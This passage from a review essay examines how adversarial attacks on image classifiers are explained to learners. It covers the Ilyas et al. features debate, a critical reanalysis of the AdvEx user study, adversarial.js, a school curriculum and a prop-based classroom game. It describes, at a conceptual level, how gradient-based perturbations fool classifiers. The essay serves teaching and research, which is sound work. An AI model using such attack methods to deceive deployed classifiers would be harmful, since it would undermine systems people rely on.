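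| AdvAttackVis | Deep-learning users, especially beginners | A case study by its own developers |
| Li and colleagues' tool | Machine-learning experts | Case studies and sessions of about 90 minutes with two outside experts |

None of these evaluations measured learning or produced evidence about people without training. You et al. consider AEVis too complex for novices, which seems likely given the knowledge its diagrams require, but they didn't test it with novices either.

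### Do attacks exploit real patterns?

Even a perfect pathway diagram would not explain why training produces models with this weakness. In an influential paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the correct label, but that a small perturbation can reverse these patterns. Training rewards a model for correct answers, so the model uses these patterns along with obvious features such as ears and wheels.

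They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a feature scaled to average zero, the definitions are roughly:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, and the minimum is over all perturbations δ within the limit. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The definition doesn't depend on whether people understand the feature. Many such features mean nothing to people, but Li and colleagues call wheels a non-robust feature for telling planes from cars.

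In the key experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image towards a random one of the dataset's ten classes and relabelled it as that class. For example, a picture of a dog might be faintly perturbed towards "cat" and labelled "cat". To a person, nearly all the labels were now wrong. The researchers then trained a new model on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

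The new model got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also helps to recognise real cats. The model still got 43.7% right in a harder version, where every class received the label of the next class on the list, so the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong label.

The online journal *Distill* published several responses that year. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled a model but taught a new model almost nothing about the target class. Some attacks therefore exploit quirks of one model. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that their argument holds as long as some attacks exploit real patterns.

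Eric Wallace objected to how *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* interpreted its experiment. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, he showed that a new model can also learn from another model's ordinary mistakes, without any perturbations. The wrong labels may therefore pass on what the first model had learned. This doesn't refute the earlier paper's account, but it suggests the experiment is less specific to adversarial attacks than it first appears.

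Researchers still disagree about why models are fooled. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Ang Li and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features are much less useful to models that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of images. They suggest that these features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a different cause. A network can store more patterns than it has neurons by letting them overlap, and an attacker may exploit the interference between them. Much of their evidence comes from small artificial models.

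Overlap would complicate pathway diagrams, because a neuron named "blue bird" might also respond to several unrelated things. Das and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons do this. If attacks exploit patterns that people have no words for, names like "ear" and "scales" may only be the nearest familiar descriptions.

### What to tell the public

A one-sentence explanation should hold whichever account of why the model is fooled turns out to be right. For example, a display could use the sentence "The program's answer can depend on tiny details that people ignore, and someone calculated which ones to change." This describes the model's sensitivity, which experiments have shown repeatedly, and makes clear that the change isn't random.

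The relabelling experiment shows that some perturbations contain useful information, but some attacks work without any hidden pattern shared by real examples. It would therefore go too far to say that the program found a hidden pattern shared by real gibbons, or to call the mistake a meaningless glitch. "The program missed the panda's ear" is a claim about one image and one model, so it needs a test on that model. A second sentence, if there is room, could say that researchers still disagree about whether the details are real regularities in pictures or accidents of training.

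## Has a display been shown to improve understanding?

Few designers have measured whether people learn anything from a display of an adversarial attack. The most thorough attempt is the evaluation of AdvEx, a teaching tool that You and colleagues built at the University of Waterloo. Before using it, ten novices correctly answered half of a short set of questions about attacks. After about 16 minutes with the tool, they got 93% right on a longer set. An improvement that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, AdvEx combines several kinds of picture with a lot of written explanation, and the study can't separate their effects.

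### What AdvEx puts on the screen

AdvEx is a web application made of linked panels. You et al. demonstrate it with the test images from CIFAR-10. The user sees two models at once, such as VGG-16 and the deeper VGG-19, or two copies of the ResNet-34 network, only one of which has had adversarial training.

On the left, each model has a chart with two bars, showing its accuracy on clean images and on attacked images. A slider below the charts sets ε, but moving it does nothing until the user presses an attack button, which starts animations across the whole page. At the strongest setting, 0.03, the fast gradient sign method changes each colour value by nearly 8 levels out of 255.

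Two scatter plots in the middle, one for each model, show every image as a circle. The left half of the circle is coloured by the true class and the right half by the model's current answer. If red means "airplane" and orange means "automobile", an airplane that the attack makes the model classify as an automobile goes from all red to half red and half orange, usually while moving across the plot. A viewer can therefore see from the circle that the answer is wrong, which the single-coloured dots in AdvAttackVis don't show.

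The plots can still mislead people about how many images fail. To avoid clutter, AdvEx divides the plot into a grid and, when the user is zoomed out, shows one sample image from each cell with that cell's most common answer. If a cell holds 60 images labelled "cat" and 40 labelled "dog", the viewer sees only an image labelled "cat". The accuracy bars are a better guide to how many images fail overall. You and colleagues also average several runs of t-SNE, the plotting method, to reduce random movement. This helps only if the runs line up, because t-SNE can return the same arrangement rotated or mirrored.

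Clicking a circle opens the panels about that image. The original photograph and the noise slide towards each other, overlap and fade into the altered photograph. The user can enlarge the original and altered photographs and compare them side by side, look at the paired confidence bars, or start the step-by-step view. That view can run on the selected image and explains the next stage of the attack each time the user presses play.

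The written material is extensive. A tutorial introduces every panel when the page opens, and background reading on attacks appears below the displays. If someone has ignored a main feature for ten minutes, an animated arrow points to it.

### Earlier versions of the tool

AdvEx grew out of a student project. In *FGSM Explainer*, Guo, Tse and colleagues describe a tool with most of the same panels, limited to 100 photographs and the fast gradient sign method. They promise an evaluation of its usability and effectiveness but instead tell a story about Bob, an imaginary expert whose image classifier is under attack. Bob tries each panel in turn and comes to understand the attack clearly. The story is a decent guide to the tool, but it isn't evidence that real users would learn from it, because Bob's understanding is made up.

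Yuzhe You then developed the tool for a master's thesis, *AdvEx* (2023), which reports user studies and expert interviews. The thesis presents the tool as useful both for teaching and for experienced practitioners who want to inspect their models, while the later paper concentrates on novice learners. The thesis abstract describes the same two-part evaluation and gives no participant numbers or scores, so counting the thesis as a second, independent test would be a mistake. The two public versions of the paper report the same 12 participants and the same quiz results.

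### The learner study

You and colleagues recruited ten men and two women, aged 21 to 31, from a local university. Their fields included computer science, data science and transportation engineering. All had completed at least one machine-learning project and at most one project on attacks. Their median self-rated experience, from 1 (novice) to 7 (expert), was 4 for machine learning and 1 for attacks.

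Each participant began with a nine-question quiz. Four questions were about basic machine learning, and five were about what AdvEx teaches on attacks. The researchers wrote the quiz with a specialist who helped develop TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training. Participants then had five minutes for the tutorial and up to 30 minutes to explore the fast gradient sign method freely. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about the tool and took a second quiz, which repeated the nine questions and added ten new ones about attacks.

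They had good reasons to concentrate. They knew a second quiz was coming, and the top three scorers would receive $10 on top of the $15 everyone got.

The main analysis leaves out two people who got fewer than half of the basic questions right in the first quiz. You et al. don't list these two separately, but their average scores can be calculated from the other rows of the table.

| Group | Basic questions, before | Basic questions, after | Attack questions, before | Attack questions, after |
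|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people in the main analysis | 85% | 82.5% | 50% | 93.33% |
| All 12 people | 75% | 77.08% | 51.67% | 90% |
| The two people left out | 25% | 50% | 60% | 73% |

The ten participants spent an average of 16.17 minutes on AdvEx, about half the time available. The paper gives a standard deviation of only 0.21 minutes, which is very unlikely to be right because it would mean that nearly all of them, exploring freely, stopped within half a minute of one another. The error, if it is one, doesn't affect the quiz scores.

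### How large was the gain?

The average score on attack questions rose by 43.33 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain this, You and colleagues used a paired t-test, which compares the average gain with how much the gains vary from person to person:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average gain, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the individual gains, and $n$ is the number of people. The result was t = 6.48, with p = 0.00011. If AdvEx had no effect and the gains were only random variation, a result this extreme would occur about once in 9,000 studies.

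The paper doesn't report how much the gains varied, but rearranging the formula gives it:

$$s_d = \frac{43.33 \times \sqrt{10}}{6.48} \approx 21 \text{ points}$$

The 95% confidence interval is then 43.33 ± 2.26 × 21/√10, or roughly 28 to 58 points, where 2.26 is the multiplier for ten people. The top of that range is hard to believe, since someone who starts at 50% can gain at most 50 points. But even the bottom, a gain of 28 points, would be substantial for 15 minutes' work.

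Dividing the average gain by $s_d$ gives a standardised effect of about 2. By the usual convention 0.8 is large, but that convention comes mainly from comparisons between separate groups. The effect of 2 compares people with themselves a short while earlier, and almost any competent lesson would produce a gain on that comparison. It therefore can't be fairly ranked against an effect of 0.5 from a study that compared two lessons.

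The two scores also come from different sets of questions, five before and fifteen after, so part of the gain could be due to easier new questions. The published figures limit how much this matters. An average of 93.33% on fifteen questions is fourteen right per person, so the ten people made ten mistakes in total. Even if all ten mistakes were on the five questions asked both times, the group would have got 40 of those 50 answers right, or 80%. The gain on identical questions was therefore at least 30 points and at most 50.

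The evidence from the ten new questions is weaker. You et al. compare participants' scores on these questions with their scores on the whole first quiz (t = 4.23) and conclude that they gained additional knowledge. That would follow if the new questions would have been as hard for participants at the start as the first quiz was, but nobody answered them before using AdvEx.

The second quiz was also too easy to show how good the tool is. People made an average of one mistake in fifteen, so a better lesson could hardly have raised their scores.

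### What else could have raised the scores?

People sometimes do better on a second quiz because they have settled in or have had time to think about the questions. The basic questions help check for this because AdvEx wasn't designed to teach that material. On those questions, the ten people went from 34 correct answers out of 40 to 33, which makes repetition a less likely explanation for their much larger gain on the questions about attacks.

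The first quiz could still have taught participants what to look for in the tool. Someone who had just missed a question about ε, for example, would know to look out for ε. This effect can't be detected from the basic questions, because participants had little chance to find the answers to those in AdvEx.

The written explanations are a bigger problem. The tutorial explained what an adversarial attack is before participants used the displays, and they could return to it or read the background material at any point. A participant could therefore have answered a question about definitions without paying attention to the moving circles. You and colleagues included the text deliberately, and they criticise other tools for offering pictures with too little guidance. Including it was probably sensible for learners, but it means the gain can be credited only to the whole package, not to the noise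 picture, the image comparison or the confidence chart.

Participants disagreed about how much the text mattered. One thought the visualizations were enough, while another would have used them alongside a textbook. The paper reports how long people used AdvEx but not how long they spent on each panel, so the times don't show how much they relied on the text.

Participants took the second quiz at the end of the same one-hour session, straight after the questionnaire. It measured what they could recall or work out within minutes of closing the tool. The study has no delayed test to show what they remembered a week later, which a teacher would want to know.

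The quiz covered what the tool teaches, so high scores don't show whether people could predict what a model would do in an unfamiliar case.

### Why was there no comparison group?

You et al. considered comparing AdvEx with another tool but found none suitable. They argue that Adversarial-Playground shows only a pair of images with their scores, which is less than a single component of AdvEx offers. Bluff shows the pathways of individual neurons, which is a different subject.

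A quiz about ε and accuracy would put Bluff's users at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the quality of its diagrams. But the simplicity of Adversarial-Playground makes it a good baseline. If learners did just as well with two pictures and a bar chart, they wouldn't need the scatter plots and animations, and a teacher could use something much easier to build. A comparison with an equally elaborate tool would be harder to interpret, because the two would differ in too many ways at once.

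In a later version of the paper, You and colleagues also explain why they did not compare AdvEx with ordinary teaching. They designed the tool to support lessons, not to replace them, and they believe its value comes from hands-on use, which they consider fundamentally different from passive learning. They add that the evaluations of two earlier teaching tools, GAN Lab and CNN Explainer, used a similar method.

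This explains why comparing AdvEx with a lecture might not test what matters, but researchers could still give two classes the same lesson, then have one use AdvEx while the other spends the same time reading. If the tool's value comes from hands-on use, the class that used it should do better. The paper assumes this advantage from the start.

The researchers could also have compared AdvEx with reduced versions of itself. One group would have used the full tool, a second the same text without the displays, and a third the text and confidence bars without the scatter plots. This would have avoided the need for a rival tool and tested the displays separately.

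Comparing the full tool with the text alone would have required many more people. If the full tool raised scores by 10 points more than the text did, and gains varied as much as they did in this study, the researchers would need about 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would have learned almost nothing from splitting 12 volunteers into two groups of six, so a before-and-after design was a reasonable first step for a study of this size. You and colleagues call for a larger sample and for tests on other attacks and image collections.

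The published evaluations of Adversarial-Playground, Bluff, AEVis and AdvAttackVis don't fill the gap, because none of them measured learning.

### Does AdvEx help people without the basics?

You and colleagues repeated their analysis with all 12 participants, including the two they had left out, and still found a significant gain (t = 5.88). They conclude that AdvEx also "proves effective for those without fundamental ML knowledge". This claim matters most for pupils and the public, but it is based on those two people.

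The test on all 12 people can't confirm the strong result, because ten of them had already produced it and the two newcomers would have to do very badly to cancel it out. The newcomers' own results matter more, and they gained far less than the other ten. Between them, they got 6 of 10 answers about attacks right before using the tool and 22 of 30 afterwards, a rise of about 13 percentage points, compared with 43 for the others.

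Even that small gain may not be real. The same two people went from 2 correct answers out of 8 to 4 out of 8 on the basic questions, a rise of 25 points on material that AdvEx doesn't aim to teach. A couple of lucky guesses could produce that rise, so a gain of 13 points is weak evidence that AdvEx improved their understanding.

Also, these two people, like everyone else in the study, had reported completing a machine-learning project and rated their experience above the lowest level. Even if they had done very well, we would have learned little about how a 14-year-old who has never heard of a classifier would do.

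*Panda or Gibbon?* (You and Zhao, 2024), a later interactive guide by the Waterloo researchers, is billed as an introduction for non-experts. It shows the fast gradient sign method attacking two ResNet-34 models. Its abstract doesn't mention any test on readers. The results from the 12 university participants don't apply to this guide, because both the tool and the intended readers are different.

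### What the experts saw in it

Seven experts tried AdvEx. Six had teaching experience, and two had earlier helped You and colleagues decide what the tool should do. Each expert had 30 minutes with the fast gradient sign method and 30 with ZOO. They thought aloud as they worked through a list of tasks on four models, and then gave an interview.

All seven liked it, and several noticed things that a pair of images can't show. One saw that ResNet held up better than VGG against the fast gradient sign method but not against ZOO, as You and colleagues report in the first version of their paper. Another noticed that ZOO tended to push images into the nearest class, while the fast gradient sign method scattered them more randomly. Two experts commented on the adversarially trained model, whose circles barely moved and whose noise pictures showed clearer shapes resembling the photographed object.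 This fits the earlier finding that perturbations against such models look less like static.

The displays contain real information, and people who know the subject can find it. You and colleagues also treat the experts' comments as confirmation that AdvEx helps learners. But an expert who says that learners "can easily identify misclassified instances" is making a prediction about other people. An expert already knows what a scatter plot of image features represents and which movements to look for. Teachers with long experience of beginners may well predict correctly, but the quiz is the only direct evidence, and it covered only one of the two attacks.

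The experts' complaints are in some ways more informative, because the experts were describing difficulties they had themselves. Two of them wanted to see the same model at two values of ε side by side. In AdvEx, the user has to move the slider back and forth and compare the plots from memory.

### Feeling that one understands

The learners' own ratings were very positive. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the median was 6 for having learned about attacks, being willing to recommend AdvEx, enjoying it, feeling engaged, and finding that the tool complemented the text. The median for feeling stressed was 1.5. Several people said they liked changing the noise level or watching the circles move. The lowest rating for engagement was a 4, from a programmer who wanted to write code.

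People are often wrong about how well they understand something. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because trying to write the explanations had shown them what they didn't know. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

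Explanations of AI systems can produce the same illusion. In 2021 Michael Chromik and colleagues showed non-technical users, 40 in moderated sessions and 107 online, explanations of a model's individual predictions. Each explanation showed how much every piece of information had pushed a prediction up or down. The participants had to infer the model's general behavior from these explanations, and their confidence in their own understanding dropped once the researchers examined that understanding. The model used tables of data, not images, and nobody was attacking it, so the size of the drop may not carry over to attack displays. But people who see a display such as the panda figure also have to generalize, from one vivid case to what attacks can do.

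The AdvEx study has a small example of the same problem. All 12 participants agreed that they had learned about attacks, with ratings of at least 5. They included the two people left out of the main analysis, whose scores on attack questions rose by only about 13 points. The ratings therefore don't distinguish people who learned a lot from those who may have learned very little.

The order of the session probably inflated participants' ratings of their own learning. They gave these ratings after enjoying a polished tool but before the second quiz tested what they had learned. They had also used the tool in person, as paid volunteers for the team that built it, and people in that position tend to be polite. Asking for the rating again after the quiz would have shown whether their confidence dropped.

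Animated displays may be especially likely to make people think they understand when they don't. An animation of a photograph and a patch of noise sliding together to make a new photograph is easy to follow, and viewers can mistake following it for understanding why the model's answer changed. They might come away satisfied and still believe that the noise contained a faint picture of a gibbon. A teacher can check for this by asking pupils to write a few sentences on why the label changed, before asking them whether they understood.

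## Do people learn more by making the attack themselves?

An animation can make people think they understand an attack when they don't. That mistake is harder to make when they have to fool a model themselves and their first attempts fail. Some tools and lessons therefore let beginners choose the image, the wrong label or the props, and see whether the model's answer changes. No published study seems to have compared people who made an attack with people who watched the same one, so the case for these tools rests on how they work, a little classroom feedback, and research on other subjects.

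### Attacks in a web browser

Kenny Song's *adversarial.js* (2020) runs entirely in a web browser. It includes images of handwritten digits and street signs, small photographs from CIFAR-10 and larger ones from ImageNet. The user picks an image and runs the model on it to see the original label and score. They then choose the wrong label they want the model to give, pick an attack and press "Generate". After a few seconds, the altered image appears with its own label and score. Another click replaces it with a picture of the noise, which is labelled as magnified but without the amplification factor.

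Song (2020), in *Breaking Your Neural Network with Adversarial Examples*, gives the example of a stop sign that the model labels "120 km/hr" with 99.9% confidence. He loosely describes the change as "tweaking a few pixels", though many common attacks change nearly every pixel slightly.

People who choose the target label themselves can steer one stop sign towards several different labels. This gives them a reason to doubt that the model is just mixing up two particular things, which they may suppose if they see only the figure of a panda becoming a gibbon.

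The tool also lets people see attacks fail. TechTalks' *Create adversarial examples with this interactive JavaScript tool*, an article from the week after the release, reports that attacks often don't work consistently, and that some only lower the model's confidence in the correct label. This corrects the tool's help text, *Non-Technical FAQ*, which says the demo can make networks predict "anything we want".

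However, the program carries out the attack once the user has made the choices, so someone can get a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign in a few clicks without finding out that the program followed a gradient. That may not have bothered Song, who mainly hoped to get practitioners and owners of real systems to take the risk seriously, since a quick demonstration could be enough for that.

Other browser tools give the user a little more to do. Lin and Soylu let people upload their own photographs, vary ε and watch a heat map change. *Adversarial attack app! Want to confuse a neural network?* introduces an app in which the user draws an apple or a pear, adds noise from the fast gradient sign method and watches what happens in each layer. The maker then challenges people to draw a fruit that resists the attack. This is probably the best part, because it encourages people to guess what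 makes a drawing easy to attack and then test the guess.

### Starting with a model that pupils can read

*Beyond Black-Boxes* (Broll and Grover, 2023) describes AI & Cybersecurity for Teens, a curriculum for American high schools. Students write programs in NetsBlox, an environment where they join blocks on a screen. They attack two simpler models before they make an adversarial image.

The first is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, which sorts made-up Twitter accounts into bots and humans. Pupils write their own rules, then complete a program that picks rules from the data. Because they can read the finished tree, they can also see how to fool it. If the tree labels accounts with more than 50 posts a day as bots and the rest as humans, a bot that posts 50 times a day passes as human. In the lesson plan, *AI & Cybersecurity for Teens*, pupils also look for the bot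 that would fool the model and tweet the most, just as an attacker tries to change the label while giving up as little as possible.

The second model detects programs that register for accounts automatically. Pupils write one of these programs, then train the model to tell it from a person by mouse movements, using measurements such as path length and average speed. The model is a weighted sum of these measurements. To learn how training finds the weights, pupils play a game of finding the lowest point on an invisible curve. Each click reveals one point on the curve and an arrow showing which way is down.

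Pupils then use the same idea for an attack. In the words of the lesson plan, they "optimize a point (to fool the model) rather than a model". In symbols, the two procedures are nearly the same:

$$\text{training: } w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w} \qquad\qquad \text{attack: } x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $x$ is a measurement, $J$ is the loss and η (eta) is the size of each step.

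Suppose the trained model computes $z = 2s - l - 1$, where $s$ is speed and $l$ is path length in convenient units, and a higher $z$ means "more likely a bot". A bot with a speed of 3 and a path length of 2 gets $z = 3$, which a two-class softmax converts to a bot score of 95%. If the bot slows down to 2 and lengthens its path to 3, $z$ drops to 0 and the score to 50%. Slowing down or lengthening the path any further makes the model label it human.

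Pupils can check all of this by hand, which nobody can do with an image classifier. When they open adversarial.js, its "Generate" button stands for a procedure they have already programmed with a few numbers. This is the best argument for leaving the browser tool until last. Broll and Grover are inconsistent about the order. Their table of activities and lesson plan put the tool after the pupils' own attack, but a picture caption puts it before.

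The small models leave out what makes adversarial images so strange, which is that people can't see the change. The bot in the example had to cut its speed by a third and lengthen its path by half, and anyone comparing the two recordings would notice. In a photograph, tiny changes add up because there are so many of them. If the bot had 1,000 measurements with the same average weight, it could reach the boundary by changing each one by 0.002. Unless a teacher adds this step, pupils may learn how to compute an attack without learning why people can't see it.

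### Feedback from teachers and pupils

*Cybersecurity Education in the Age of AI* (Grover, Broll and Babb, 2023) reports on two online workshops for teachers. Seven teachers attended the first, which ran for 15 hours in autumn 2021. The six who completed the surveys gave the activities an average of 4.5 out of 5 for innovativeness, and their average self-rated comfort with AI topics rose from 2.7 to 3.7.

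The second workshop lasted a week in summer 2022. Seven teachers signed up and five took part. The five had agreed to try the activities with their own pupils, and they estimated on a scale from 1 to 100 how likely they were to teach each one.

| Activity | Median likelihood of teaching it |
|---|---|
| Ciphers and cryptography | 100 |
| Discussing deep fakes | 100 |
| Writing a registration bot | 98 |
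| Decision tree for Twitter bots and phishing emails | 80 |
| Detecting the registration bot with gradient descent | 70 |
| Generating an adversarial example | 70 |

The last two activities had the lowest ratings. Some teachers felt that material such as gradient descent went "too much in the weeds of AI" for an introductory cybersecurity course. But the curriculum's main strength is its order, and a class that skips gradient descent and goes straight to adversarial.js misses the explanation of what the button does. Five volunteers are too few to show how common this reluctance is, but teachers who hadn't promised to use the activities are unlikely to be keener.

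The only results from pupils come from one class of nine, whose teacher used a few of the activities in autumn 2022. According to a preliminary analysis, the pupils enjoyed the activities and wanted to learn more, and they most liked the chat app and the activities built on it. Grover and colleagues give no measure of what the pupils understood, and no later results seem to have appeared. In her keynote talk *Teaching AI in K-12*, Grover (2023) still listed adversarial.js among the curriculum's guided explorations and recommended that the field gather evidence on which ideas suit which ages.

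In a related school project, 12 girls attacked AI tools with text. Heverin's *Developing AI-Security Self-Efficacy Through Prompt Injection Research in a High School Classroom* examined their belief in their own abilities, which is different from understanding.

### Fooling a classifier with props

Breakable Machine is a Finnish classroom game for ages 10 to 15 that involves no programming. Hilke, Pope and colleagues designed it, described it in *Breakable Machine* (2025) and presented it at an AI conference in January 2026. The teacher sets a target label such as "doctor" or "bear", and pupils use the cameras on their own devices to try to get the highest possible score for it. They can put on glasses, change the lighting, hold up objects or stand in front of a different background.

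In the game, the teacher can unlock two kinds of clue for pupils. The first is a heat map showing which areas of the camera picture contributed most to the score. In a "doctor" example, it highlights a white shirt, a shoe string and a pen in a pocket. The second is access to the training images. A leaderboard on the classroom projector also shows the best pictures, so pupils who are stuck can borrow ideas from them.

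In one example, the classifier labels an empty drinking glass "astronaut" with high confidence. Hilke and colleagues suggest this might be because all the astronauts in the training images have a round glass visor. A pupil could work this out the same way, by noticing that the heat map highlights the glass and then looking for something similar in the training images.

The explanation is plausible but untested. The heat map has only 7 by 7 cells, so it can show that the glass mattered but not whether the model responded to its roundness, its transparency or the reflections on it. Pupils could find out more by holding up a round plate, then a square glass jar. If the model has no label for drinking glasses, "astronaut" may also have scored highest partly because the other labels fitted even worse. Removing the glass and checking the score for the empty background would be a good first test.

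A pupil can get a high score without doing any of this. For example, a pupil who copies the leader's glass can come second without being able to explain the result. The teacher can hide the scores, and could also give credit to pupils who correctly predict what an object will do before anyone holds it up.

Hilke and colleagues want pupils to learn, among other things, that a confident answer can be wrong, which people often miss when they read a confidence chart. The game shows this well because pupils know they are holding a glass. But Hilke and colleagues call an early version of their paper "non-empirical", and in the conference version they leave the evaluation of learning to future work. Teachers and children helped develop and test the game, though the paper includes no results from this.

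### Are props and pixels the same lesson?

Hilke and colleagues call the activity an adversarial attack and distinguish it from attacks on pixels. The glass fits the usual definition, since a person would still call it a glass. A convincing doctor costume fits less well, because if a pupil in a white coat also looks like a doctor to the class, the model has hardly made a mistake.

| | Props in Breakable Machine | Calculated perturbation in adversarial.js |
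|---|---|---|
| What changes | The scene in front of the camera | The colour values in the image |
| How the attacker finds it | Guesses, clues and trial and error | A program optimises the image |
| What a person sees | An obvious object | Often little or no difference |
| Likely reason it works | A visible pattern in the training images | Disputed |

A visible pattern of this kind is easy to reproduce. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness Requires An Active Teacher* (2020) describes a model trained to tell disks from squares. In the training images, all the squares had a texture and none of the disks did. The model learned the texture instead of the shape. Its accuracy approached 100% on new images of the same kind and 0% on textured disks and plain squares. When the researchers gave it extra information about which features to use, it did nearly as well on the textured disks and plain squares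 as on the other images.

A class could fully understand that failure and why the remedy makes sense. Adding pictures of astronauts without visors, and of glasses labelled separately, should weaken the link between glass and "astronaut". Calculated perturbations are harder to fix. Even models trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs fail when each colour value changes by one level.

A child can find the glass example by looking, while the change to the panda takes a calculation and is almost impossible to see. The difference isn't simply that props are physical and perturbations are digital. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) fed a classifier adversarial images that had passed through a phone camera, and it still got a large fraction of them wrong. An attacker can also calculate a change that is meant to be visible, such as stickers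 for a stop sign.

Learning about props could still help pupils understand perturbations. They learn that a model can rely on things they would ignore, and that its answer can be confident and absurd. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that many perturbations exploit faint patterns that help predict the label, the visor resembles those patterns but is large and visible. A teacher could say that the panda attack works like the glass, except that the clues are too faint for people to notice. The comparison is much weaker if perturbations mostly exploit quirks of one model.

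The game could also give pupils ideas that are reasonable for props but wrong for the usual attacks on photographs. The glass seems to have worked because it looks a bit like a visor, so pupils may expect the panda noise to look a bit like a gibbon. They may also think that an attacker has to put something in front of the camera and that an alert person would spot it. And since they succeeded by trying things at random, they may think random noise works as well as any other.

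Nobody seems to have tested which of these effects is stronger. Until someone does, it would be sensible to teach both kinds of attack and explain that they differ. After the game, a teacher could photograph the empty classroom and use a program to perturb the picture towards "astronaut". Pupils would then see that a change they can't see can produce the same wrong label as a glass in plain view.

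### What research on active use suggests

*A Meta-Study of Algorithm Visualization Effectiveness* (Hundhausen, Douglas and Stasko, 2002) reviewed 24 experiments on whether visualisations of algorithms, such as animations, help computer science students. In 11 of them, a group using visualisation did significantly better than a comparison group. Ten found no significant difference. Two found a gain that could have come from something other than the visualisation, and in one the students who used visualisation did significantly worse.

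Experiments that varied how actively students worked, for example by having them predict the next step, enter their own data or program the algorithm, found significant differences more often than experiments that varied what was on the screen. Hundhausen and colleagues concluded that how students use a visualisation matters more than what it shows them. Counting significant results is crude because it ignores the size of each gain and treats a small experiment that missed a real effect as evidence against it. Still, the pattern is a reason to be wary of spending months improving the graphics.

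Larger reviews of other subjects have found broadly similar results. *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman et al., 2014) combined 225 studies of university courses. Exam scores were about 6% higher with active learning, and students in traditional lectures were about one and a half times as likely to fail.

But in *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (2011), Alfieri and colleagues found that people who had to discover things without help learned less than people who were taught explicitly (d = −0.38). Discovery with guidance, such as feedback or worked examples, worked better than other kinds of teaching (d = 0.30). These results favour the teenagers' curriculum, with its graded steps, over giving people a link to adversarial.js and inviting them to play. Breakable Machine is somewhere in between, and Hilke and colleagues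 recommend using it within a longer project, with pupils who already know what training data and confidence scores are.

Studies with children also support this. Broll and Grover cite work by Hitron and colleagues (2019), who found that children aged 10 to 13 could grasp labelling and evaluation, two basic parts of machine learning, if the activity let them see these steps. Only using a trained model didn't show what was going on inside it.

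Pupils' opinions are not enough to show whether a hands-on lesson works. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) taught university physics students the same material through either active work or a polished lecture. The active group scored higher on a test but felt they had learned less. A class that struggles to program an attack might therefore learn more than one that watches a beautiful animation, even if it rates the lesson lower.

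The research on algorithms applies best to the procedure of an attack. The fast gradient sign method has definite steps, like a method for sorting a list, so a student's prediction of the next step is either right or wrong. The research applies less well to why the model responds to the result, because researchers don't agree on an answer that pupils could work towards. Also, most of the students in those 24 experiments were at university, and a 12-year-old with a drinking glass may learn quite differently.

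Clicking isn't necessarily active in the sense that mattered in these studies, either. In the AdvEx study by You and colleagues, learners moved sliders and launched attacks, and their quiz scores rose by 43 points, but the study had no comparison group that only watched. Someone who presses "Generate" and waits is doing little more than someone watching a video. Learners could easily write down a prediction first. Before running adversarial.js on a stop sign, for example, pupils could guess which of two target labels the attack will reach more easily, and give a reason that the result could contradict.

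## What do untrained people believe about attacks, and does seeing one change their trust?

Unlike pupils who predict what an attack will do to a stop sign, most drivers probably haven't heard that such attacks exist. In three surveys, students and paid online workers were asked whether a machine would cope with a road sign or road surface that someone had altered. These participants are closer to the general public than the machine-learning students who tested AdvEx.

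### Would a machine recognise this stop sign?

In *Drivers' Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems* (2022), Garcia, Mishler and colleagues surveyed 281 students at Old Dominion University in Virginia, who took part for course credit. The analysis covers the 205 who passed two attention checks, and their average age was about 22. Part of the data had already appeared in a short conference paper, *Predicting a Malicious Stop Sign*, so the two publications describe one study.

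Most of the 62 questions were about people's knowledge of AI and trust in it, but four were about stop signs. Participants saw an ordinary stop sign and the same sign under a transparent, multicoloured film, but were not told that the film was an attack. The researchers had computed the film with a method that Eykholt and colleagues published in 2017. For each picture, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that it showed a stop sign, and how strongly they agreed that current AI technology would classify it as one.

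| Who is judging the sign | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 4.96 | 4.92 | 0.04 |
| AI, as the participant imagines it | 4.50 | 4.15 | 0.35 |

Participants did expect the film to cause more trouble for AI than for themselves. To measure how large such a difference is, the researchers used partial eta squared, which compares the variation that a factor explains with the variation left unexplained:

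$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{df_1 \times F}{df_1 \times F + df_2}$$

$F$ is the result of the significance test, and $df_1$ and $df_2$ depend on the number of conditions and people. By convention, an effect size of 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large. The drop in the AI ratings has an effect size of 0.16.

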